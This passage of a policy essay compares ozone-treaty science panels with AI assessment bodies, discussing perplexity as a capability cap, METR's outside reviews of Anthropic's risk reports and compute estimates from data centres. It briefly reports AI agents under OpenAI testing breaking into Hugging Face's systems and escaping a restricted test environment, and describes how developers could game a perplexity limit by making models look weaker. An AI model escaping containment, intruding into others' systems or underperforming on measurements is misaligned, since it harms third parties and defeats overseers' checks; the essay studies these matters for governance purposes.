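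| Timetable | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | A report every year, and short briefs when the panel sees a need |
| Output in 2026 | Second edition, 3 February | Preliminary report, 1 July, and a brief on loss of control, 21 September |
| Who must respond | Nobody | Nobody, although the panel presents its report to a UN meeting |

The Safety Report's second edition was meant to inform a summit in India later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The UN panel had less than five months to write its preliminary report. The report covered seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

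### Proposals that draw on ozone and climate

In 2023 Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed a "Commission on Frontier AI" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They named the SAP as a possible model, along with the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES. They expected the commission to struggle because there was so little research on the risks of advanced AI for it to assess, and suggested that it encourage more.

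A year later Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single institution could do all the work. They wanted a broad yearly assessment under the UN and a narrower one, led by independent scientists, on advanced AI. The present arrangement is close to this. Bengio heads both bodies, which should make them easier to coordinate but also makes each a weaker check on the other.

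Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the UN panel with the IPCC and IPBES in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that such a body loses credibility if governments interfere too much and becomes irrelevant if it ignores them. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel is run, but developed countries firmly opposed this. The resulting resolution was vague and did not settle how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member governments decides those rules.

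A plenary could also lead to disputes over timetables like those in the IPCC. The ozone treaty offers a compromise in which the parties write the questions and leave the answers to the experts. The General Assembly could likewise send the AI panel a few questions each year. At present the panel chooses the subjects of its own briefs, so it can respond quickly to events, but no government has said in advance that it wants the answers.

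### A duty to consider the findings

The UN panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, less than a week after the preliminary report came out. The Dialogue cannot regulate or enforce anything. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to wait, but said that what they do with the science is "up to all of us" (Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026)).

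The ozone record suggests that a duty to consider the findings would achieve little by itself. The parties received regular reports on quarantine uses of methyl bromide and on feedstocks, but set no limits on either. The reports had more effect when the treaty already contained a limit that the parties could tighten by adjustment.

The EU has a similar arrangement for AI. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to dangerous models. Expert advice can therefore influence binding rules, but those rules apply in only one market.

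On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and loosen them as safeguards improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

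Assessment can be useful before controls exist. The 1985 ozone assessment came two years before the Montreal Protocol and helped end the contest between national reviews. The AI bodies are probably closer to that stage than to today's SAP. The UN panel seems to have avoided the 1985 assessors' mistake of leaving out what nobody had yet measured. Its September brief concerns AI agents that, while OpenAI was testing them, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) explains that the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

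### A feasibility panel and its members

Neither AI body has an equivalent of TEAP. The UN panel covers management and governance as one of its seven areas, and its 40 members must also cover subjects such as agriculture and education. A separate panel could assess whether a company can supervise an AI agent that works for days, what the supervision would cost, and how much it would slow the work. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. At present, the company that built the model would judge that.

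Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that competing AI companies find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private. Their researchers learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which often lack the necessary detail. TEAP's committees gave rival companies a protected place to discuss similar problems, and a similar panel could do the same for AI companies.

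However, companies lent engineers to TEAP's predecessor when a limit was already in force and they needed help to meet it. An AI committee formed before any limit might spend its time explaining why limits are impractical, as the American studies of CFCs did in 1979. Some evidence suggests that AI companies would be more cooperative. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause had put it at a real disadvantage to its competitors. A company in that position has a reason to want its rivals to adopt the same safeguards.

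Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies, and Oweke doubts whether disclosure can protect the panel from the industry's influence. The UN panel mostly judges benefits and harms, and the ozone panels largely keep industry experts away from judgments about harm. A feasibility panel would probably need a much larger share of industry experts, since they know how companies train and supervise the models.

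TEAP's disclosure rules would be a reasonable start, but the financial interests in AI are far larger than a refrigeration expert's shares in an equipment maker. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 created fortunes of over $100 million, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026). Disclosing a stake of that size would inform readers but wouldn't make its owner more impartial, so a panel might have to exclude people whose stakes exceed some limit.

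The leading developers might also all prefer loose limits, and then none would have a reason to challenge another's excuses. TEAP's founders dealt with this by recruiting companies that used CFCs and at first excluding those that made them. The equivalent for AI would be banks, hospitals and software firms that run agents, and security companies that respond when agents misbehave. They could judge whether a safeguard works in practice, but they know much less about training, so the panel would still need some of the developers' staff.

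### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity. A language model predicts text in small pieces called tokens. Its loss, L, depends on the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^L

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

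*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods harness abilities that a model gains by learning to predict an enormous amount of text, so the quality of prediction shows the underlying progress. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that prediction quality has kept working as a measure while many tests of ability became obsolete.

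Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's scores and several objections. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan argues that a limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

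Results from OpenAI's own models support him on the first point. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities to GPT-4o's 127, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart.

A limit might halve the speed of progress at most, judging by Ivanov's study of models that anyone can download, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (confidence interval 35–75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit left them no other way to improve.

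It is also hard to compare perplexity between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose that two equally good models each need 0.8 bits to encode one byte of text. If one uses tokens of four bytes on average and the other tokens of five, their perplexities are:

2^(0.8 × 4) ≈ 9.2

2^(0.8 × 5) = 16

Reporting bits per byte for every model would easily solve this problem, but cheating is harder to prevent. Under a cap, a developer would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is, and could, for example, leave text similar to the test text out of the training data. An outside body could help by keeping the test text secret and changing it often, but the incentive to cheat would remain.

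Ozone depletion potential is an imperfect measure too, but it connects a tonne of gas to a loss of ozone, and a gas keeps the same properties when governments start to regulate it. Nobody has a formula that connects perplexity to harm, and developers can change their methods to get around the measure.

Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning also has a close precedent. Limits weighted by ODP gave companies no reason to avoid HFCs, and the parties later had to limit those separately. For AI, a second measure would have to cover reinforcement learning from the start. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki's proposal allows for this with a set of limits based on loss and other measurements. Perplexity on its own would probably be more useful as a guide to trends, like equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC), than as a legal limit.

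### Checking a company's account

METR's October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is one of the clearest examples of an outside check. In August, Anthropic had reported a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

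The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The review was more like carefully reading a factory's emissions records than measuring the air outside. It was still worth doing, because the reviewers learned something from the internal version that the public could not.

METR had much better access for its next assessment. Six of its staff received nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic had no veto over their published risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). In November, METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably the main cause.

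Anthropic's public August report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put it just below two and conceded that it might be higher, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had both set the threshold and judged whether its models had reached it.

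The public cannot repeat METR's analysis the way any competent modeller can repeat the SAP's estimate of HFC-23 emissions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Kahn reports that METR also could not examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

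Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators as well. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This difficulty has no equivalent in ozone science, since publishing the concentration of HFC-23 does not help anyone emit more of it. A company with trade secrets also has a commercial interest in making this objection. A few members of the UN panel could be allowed to see the redacted evidence in confidence, as TEAP's experts were with Canada's data on destroying CFCs.

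*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and close social ties to people at AI companies. METR acknowledges the ties and works in a building that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Even so, its findings do not look lenient. In May 2026 it concluded that part of an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support the claim of low risk, and at the time expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026). The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it evaluates, whereas scientists at a monitoring station can sample the air without a chemical company's permission.

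### A faster cycle

In October 2023, when the parties wrote the questions for the 2026 ozone assessments, GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. By the time those reports were due, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2. A four-year cycle would be too slow for AI, and even a yearly one leaves large gaps. For example, the Safety Report of February 2026 came before the Hugging Face incident, METR's estimate of faster research, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an Anthropic mathematician using an unreleased model.

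Both AI bodies already publish short updates between full reports. The Safety Report's team issued two in late 2025, and the UN panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident within months. The ozone panels do something similar in their yearly progress reports. Oweke warns that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The lighter scrutiny seems acceptable if the panel marks its conclusions as provisional and checks them again in the next full report.

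Governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act, the UN panel said in July, according to Xinhua. More frequent reports do not solve this problem. Governments faced it with long-lived gases in the 1980s, but chemists could at least calculate how long CFCs would stay in the air. There is no comparable way to calculate when an AI model will become too capable to control.

### Without an atmosphere

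Anyone could measure CFCs and HFC-23 in the air, whatever the manufacturers reported. Most of what happens inside an AI company leaves no such trace. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, and Ivanov could measure the perplexity of downloadable models without asking their makers. But companies also use their strongest models internally before release, as Anthropic did with the model behind the Riemann proof. Incidents can reveal some of this internal use, particularly when the victim is another organisation with its own records, as with Hugging Face.

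Data centres are probably the nearest thing to an emission, because they are large, use a lot of electricity and show up in satellite images. Suppose that a site uses one gigawatt and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The site then has about 700,000 chips. If each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, the total over 100 days (8.6 million seconds) is:

700,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.6 million ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations

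That is about 240 times the EU's threshold, so an outsider would have reason to question a company's claim to have trained only small models. The estimate is only an upper limit on training, though, because the company also uses the same chips to answer customers' questions and run experiments. It also becomes less informative as developers learn to get more capability from each operation. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks such gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration, and therefore prefers to base limits on perplexity rather than computing power.

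Legal duties could replace some of the missing measurements. Governments could require companies to report serious incidents, keep records of training runs and let inspectors compare those records with electricity bills and chip purchases. Inspectors would still depend on the companies' own records. The HFC-23 case shows that such records can be hard to check even when the total is measured reliably.
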